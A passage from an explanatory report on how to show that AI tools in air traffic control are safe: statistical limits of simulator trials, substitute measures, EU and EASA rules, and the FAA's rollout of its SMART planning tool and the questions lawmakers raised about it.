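| The tool misses a conflict because it holds the wrong level for an aircraft | Short-term conflict alert and the controller's own scan | Whether the alert works with the same wrong level, and how soon controllers notice |
| The tool sends a clearance that creates a new conflict | A pause in which the controller can object | Share of faulty clearances that controllers stop |
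| The tool stops working | An alarm and a return to manual control | Time to take over, and the smallest separation during the takeover |
| The controller accepts faulty advice | A display of the expected separation, and training | Acceptance rates for sound and faulty advice, measured separately |

The evidence has to cover both when the tool works and when it fails. Suppose controllers without the tool deal with 20 in every 100,000 conflicts too late. With the tool working, the figure falls to 10. When the tool fails, it rises to 1,000, because controllers have lost track of the traffic. If the tool fails in 0.1 per cent of conflicts, the overall figure is about 11, a clear improvement. If it fails in 1 per cent, the figure is about 20 and the tool brings no benefit. If years of supervising the tool also double the number of late responses during failures, the figure rises to about 30,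 and the sector is less safe than it was without the tool.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a safety case should cover the out-of-the-loop problem. A trial limited to normal running would show only the fall from 20 to 10.

Another common weakness is treating mitigations as independent when they are not. If the tool misses one conflict in 1,000, the controller overlooks one in ten of those, and the short-term conflict alert fails for one in 20 of the conflicts that both have missed, only one conflict in 200,000 gets past all three. But if the tool misses conflicts because of wrong altitude reports, and the alert uses the same reports, the alert offers no protection. One conflict in 10,000 then gets through, 20 times as many.

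### Why a simulator cannot settle the question

Suppose a team runs a simulation for N hours and no serious event occurs. If such events happen at random at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rN). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

e^(−rN) = 0.05, so r = 3.0/N

A trial with 20 event-free hours therefore rules out only rates above 3/20, or 0.15 an hour. That is about one event every seven hours, which is far too high for any control centre. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 hours without an event, or just over two years with fifty simulators running eight hours a day. If one event occurred in that time, the upper bound would rise to about 1.6 in 100,000 hours, and the trial would have to continue to roughly 474,000 hours.

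These figures are illustrative, and the target is not a regulatory one. The figures are also optimistic in equating a simulated hour with an hour of real work, because participants in a simulation know that nobody can die and that something is likely to go wrong before the run ends.

The bound also describes only one system, while showing that safety is unchanged requires comparing the new system with the old one. If the same team then ran 20 event-free hours with the old system, it would have a bound of 0.15 events an hour for each system and no information about which is safer.

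### Measuring something more common than accidents

Safety specialists get around this by measuring more frequent events or by deliberately creating the rare ones. Each method relies on an assumption that may fail when a machine takes over part of the work.

| Substitute | What researchers count | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of separation | Aircraft that come closer than the minimum | The share that would become accidents stays the same |
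| Late detections | Conflicts noticed with little time left | Less time leads to worse outcomes |
| Injected failures | How often and how fast people recover | People react as they would to a real, unexpected failure |
| Shadow running | Errors the tool makes with live traffic | Errors would be the same if controllers acted on the output |
| Monitoring after introduction | Incidents before and after the change | Traffic, staffing and reporting have not changed as well |

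Losses of separation are the most direct substitute, but automation can change how likely each one is to end in a collision. Suppose a tool halves the number of losses by solving the easy conflicts. If controllers notice the remaining ones later, and each is three times as likely to end in a collision, the risk of collision rises by half even though there are fewer losses. Researchers therefore need to record how severe each loss was and how much time remained when someone acted.

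Late detections occur often enough to compare in a simulator. In the example of aircraft A and B, a 10° turn is no longer enough after just under two minutes, so a team could count how many conflicts controllers notice after the simplest solution has stopped working. This count is not very informative about conflicts that the tool resolves before any human sees them, because they are not counted as late even though the controller may not have detected them at all.

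Injecting failures deliberately saves the most testing time. If engineers have good evidence that a tool fails dangerously no more than once in 1,000 hours, and controllers recover from all of 300 injected failures, the true share of failed recoveries is probably below 3/300, or 1 per cent. Multiplying the two limits gives fewer than 1 unrecovered failure in 100,000 hours. This takes 300 tests instead of 300,000 hours.

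The saving depends on the failures being realistic and the tests independent. A controller who faced ten failures in one afternoon would start to expect them, so the later tests would not be independent. Giving each controller only one unexpected failure would avoid this, but would require 300 controllers. The tests may also omit the most dangerous failures because the team did not think of them.

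In shadow running, the tool receives live traffic but nobody acts on its output. This is a good way to find missed conflicts and false alarms under real weather and data faults. It works less well for testing the tool's proposed solutions, because the controller solves the conflict another way and nobody sees what the tool's clearance would have led to. It also does not test how controllers would rely on the tool, which is often the main uncertainty.

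Only monitoring after introduction covers the finished system with the people who use it. It also accumulates operating hours quickly. A group of centres with 200 sectors open for 12 hours a day would log 300,000 sector-hours in about four months. The drawback is that passengers are aboard while the evidence is being gathered.

Even then, the comparison needs many events. Suppose a centre records 20 losses of separation in the year before a change and 20 in the year after, with equal traffic. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.54 to 1.86, so the true rate may have fallen by almost half or risen by 86 per cent. To rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, the centre would need about 160 events in each period. The same reasoning applies to equivalence tests of workload.

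The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats monitoring as part of approving a change. The FAA's *ATO SMS Manual* (2026), the safety management manual of its Air Traffic Organization, covers how to predict the risk that will remain, set safety performance targets, and plan how often and for how long to monitor. It has separate provisions for operations that meet the predicted risk and those that do not.

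### What European rules require

In Europe, Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373 applies to every provider of air traffic services, whether or not a new tool contains AI. Before changing its equipment, procedures or staffing arrangements, a provider must notify the competent authority and assess the safety of the change. The assessment must cover the links between the new parts and the rest of the system, the planned degraded modes, and the transition into service. The provider must also specify what it will monitor afterwards.

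The regulation comes close to defining safety neutrality. Its safety criteria require a prediction that the system will be as safe after the change as it was before. A provider that expects a reduction in safety must justify it openly, by showing either that later improvements will offset a temporary reduction or that the change has other benefits if the reduction is permanent. A tool can therefore be lawful without being strictly safety neutral, but the change must never create an unacceptable risk.

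Each criterion can be a level of risk or "another measure that relates to safety risk". Providers may use losses of separation or late detections, but they must justify the link to risk. That link is harder to justify for a level 3 tool than for a new radar display, because the tool may change it.

The authority decides whether to review a change by considering how complex or unfamiliar the provider's argument is likely to be and how severe the consequences could be. A tool that learns from recorded traffic and sends its own clearances would be a strong candidate for review on both grounds. If the authority reviews a change, the provider must wait for approval before putting it into service. Since 2023, European rules have also provided for EASA to certify equipment that controllers use to separate aircraft. A certificate covers the product, but each provider must still assess it in its own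 sectors with its own staff.

None of this was written with machine learning in mind, and EASA's guidance fills some of the gap. The 2024 issue groups its objectives into four blocks:

- an analysis of the application, including its safety and ethics
- assurance of the data, the learning process and the trained model
- human factors, including explanations for the user and teamwork between people and AI
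- mitigation of the risk that remains when nobody can fully explain the model

Under the human-factors objectives, developers should show that an explanation lets the user judge whether an output is appropriate. The objectives for teamwork cover how the user and the system share tasks, communicate and deal with errors. These are useful things to test in a trial, but the guidance sets no pass mark, such as the share of faulty advisories that controllers must catch. The 2024 issue also concentrated on supervised and unsupervised learning and left reinforcement learning for later, although the conflict tools in TAPAS and MAHALO both used it.

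EASA is now turning this guidance into regulatory material. In November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI, and invited comments until February 2026. It planned a second proposal to apply these specifications to specific fields of aviation. The June 2026 draft of the guidance's third issue would also cover EASA's level 3.

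The EU's AI Act affects air traffic control mostly through aviation law. It amended the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future rules on AI safety components, including those for air traffic management, must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act's own list of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure includes road traffic but not air traffic. The maker of a conflict resolver can therefore expect these duties to appear in EASA's specifications, where they can fit alongside the existing safety assessment.

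### Does an explanation count as evidence of safety?

An explanation of a clearance is mostly a means of oversight. It helps a person decide whether to accept, change or stop an action, but it is not evidence that the next clearance will be safe. The EU AI Act likewise lists human oversight separately from accuracy and robustness, and a developer cannot make up for an inaccurate model by describing its outputs well.

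A safety case would usually present the explanation as a mitigation, supported by a measurement of how well it works. Suppose a tool gives faulty advice once in 1,000 advisories and controllers catch half of those faults. Five faulty advisories in 10,000 then get through. If a trial shows that a better display raises the catch rate to 80 per cent, only two get through, and the provider can claim that reduction. Without a measured catch rate, the provider can't claim any safety benefit for the display, even if users find it clear. ARTIMATION and MAHALO provide no such figure, because neither tested deliberately faulty advice.

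Explanations can contribute to the evidence more directly during development. For example, attribution scores can reveal that a model predicts hotspots from departure times instead of traffic, a defect that ordinary testing might have missed. A record of the options a tool considered can also help investigators after an incident. Both uses depend on the explanation accurately describing the real system. A decision tree that imitates a neural network but disagrees with it in one case out of ten would be unreliable evidence of how the network works.

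The safety case also has to include the time controllers spend reading the display, because it can help them catch more faulty advice and still make them more likely to miss unrelated events.

### SMART, an American planning tool in live use

On 21 September 2026, the FAA began using an AI-supported tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) to plan, but not control, traffic at the three main airports around Washington (Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington). Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the tool combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where demand will exceed capacity. It then helps planners find flights to reroute or reschedule before congestion builds.

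The FAA's one-page description, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, calls SMART a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems. It gives airlines and the FAA a shared picture of schedules, weather and capacity before flights depart, and updates its forecasts through the day. The description says SMART will identify "potential conflicts", but these are mostly clashes between schedules, routes and capacity, not predicted losses of separation, which controllers still have to find and solve. SMART therefore resembles the TAPAS flow-management prototype far more than any of the conflict tools.

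#### Who makes the decision?

FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre forwards them to the facilities that handle the affected airspace, and local managers decide whether to act on them, according to Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers*.

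Other accounts give controllers a larger role. Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, quotes a newspaper report that controllers can follow or ignore the recommendations. WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026) cites an FAA statement that controllers remain responsible for every final decision. These accounts may be compatible, since a controller can always refuse to turn an aircraft into danger. But a controller who receives eight extra flights because a manager accepted a reroute has had little say in the plan.

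Several human checks also provide less protection when reviewers rely on each other. If each of three reviewers independently catches half of the bad recommendations, one in eight gets through. If the later two skip their own checks because they assume the specialists in Washington have already checked, half get through.

#### What critics and controllers' representatives said

More than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA on 9 October to pause the tool. They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports and knew of no effort to train staff (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). Several sources had told them that front-line workers heard about the launch only days in advance, or not at all. The lawmakers also worried about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations, especially among overworked staff. They objected to the choice of Washington,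 where a mid-air collision killed 67 people in January 2025.

The concern about overwork has some basis, since the FAA employs about 11,000 controllers and hopes to reach 12,563, according to TechSpot's *Air traffic control assisted by AI could arrive*. However, the planners and managers who read the recommendations are the most exposed to automation bias here. Controllers would be affected mainly through the traffic that reaches their sectors.

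Others doubted the benefits more than the safety. Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, reports that some critics think the tool will not solve the bigger problems of American air traffic control. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that some sceptics wonder whether technology that helps airline dispatchers can scale to a whole country's airspace. A dispatcher looks after one airline's flights, while the FAA has to balance the interests of all airlines.

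Controllers' representatives were more favourable. Nick Daniels, president of the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, described SMART as planning ahead of the day's traffic while people still separate the aircraft. Speaking about modernisation in general, he told the public radio network NPR in April that controllers can do more of the critical work if technology takes over more of the routine work (WYSU, 2026). This is the usual hope for automation, but experiments on people who supervise machines give reasons to test it. It is more plausible for a planning tool like SMART than for one that solves conflicts, because SMART does not take over the controller's scan.

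At least one critic, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, said that a conversation with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, had eased some worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). A private conversation may reassure a legislator, but it gives others no evidence to check.

#### What the FAA has published

The lawmakers' questions covered much the same topics as a safety case. They asked whether the FAA had completed and signed a safety risk management document, whether it had skipped any review steps to meet the launch date, and how the tool performed in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages. They also asked whether staff could override a recommendation after local managers had accepted it, and whether anyone recorded such overrides. Their letter cites a White House memorandum that classes AI in traffic control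 systems as "high-impact", a label that requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and adequate training. They asked for answers by 19 October.

On 10 November, the FAA announced the expansion of SMART to all 22 US en-route centres. Ryan and Pope both note that the announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. The lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any nationwide deployment, but the announcement came on day 50. The FAA may have completed assessments that it has not released. Without published assessments, outsiders cannot judge whether the FAA expanded early because of good results or a tight schedule.

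The published results concern efficiency. According to the FAA, planners moved 180 flights to other routes with SMART's help. On average, each of these flights saved 10 minutes and used almost 80 gallons less fuel. The total savings were 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons over seven weeks, with three or four reroutes a day. The averages cover only the flights that planners moved. They do not show how the reroutes affected other flights in the receiving sectors, or how many of the 180 flights would have been rerouted without SMART.

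The trial's results also provide almost no evidence about safety. Even if none of the 180 reroutes contributed to a serious event, the upper bound on the risk would be 3/180, or one event in 60 reroutes. Nobody thinks the risk is nearly that high, but that confidence comes from the controllers and safety nets that remain in place, not from the trial.

#### How a planning tool could affect safety

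A planning tool can still create hazards. Suppose one sector has 46 flights due in an hour and can handle 40, while its neighbour has 30 due and can also handle 40. Moving eight flights leaves each sector with 38, which appears to solve the problem. But if the neighbour is short of a controller and can handle only 35, the plan creates a new overload there. SMART's data include staffing, so it should avoid this mistake when the data are current. A safety test would need to check what it recommends when the data are an hour old.

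Controllers' workload could also fall. Bedford listed this among the expected gains when the FAA announced the $875 million, 12-year contract with Air Space Intelligence in June. Fewer overloaded sectors would probably mean fewer rushed decisions. The FAA could test this by recording how often sectors exceed capacity, asking controllers to rate their workload, and comparing losses of separation per flight hour. The figures released in November include none of these measures.

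The FAA can learn more about SMART's effect if some centres start using it months before others, because analysts can then compare centres over the same season and in similar weather. If all 22 start together, analysts can compare only before and after, and SMART's effect will be mixed up with those of winter weather, holiday traffic and new recruits.

The FAA originally planned to limit the first deployment to traffic at 24,000 feet and above, which its adviser Steve Fulton called a "bounded introduction" in June, according to CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026). Starting at high altitude is sensible because planners usually have more time and more alternative routes there than near an airport.

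### Live use in Europe

European examples are closer to the controller's own task but offer little data on the effects. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* reports that the British provider NATS is testing an AI system called Aimee at London's Heathrow airport. Aimee has a 360-degree camera view and is meant to help controllers keep track of aircraft in different places. It is a tower tool, and a camera-based system fails in different ways from one that predicts conflicts at 35,000 feet.

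The conflict display at Maastricht is a better example, because en-route controllers have used it operationally since 2024. The display leaves the choice to the controller, so its safety case does not have to cover a machine that sends clearances. In simulator experiments, participants sometimes used such displays to let aircraft pass closer together. Radar recordings from before and after the display's introduction would show whether licensed controllers do the same with real traffic, how often the remaining margin is too small to absorb a delayed readback, and whether controllers let aircraft pass closer together more often over the years.
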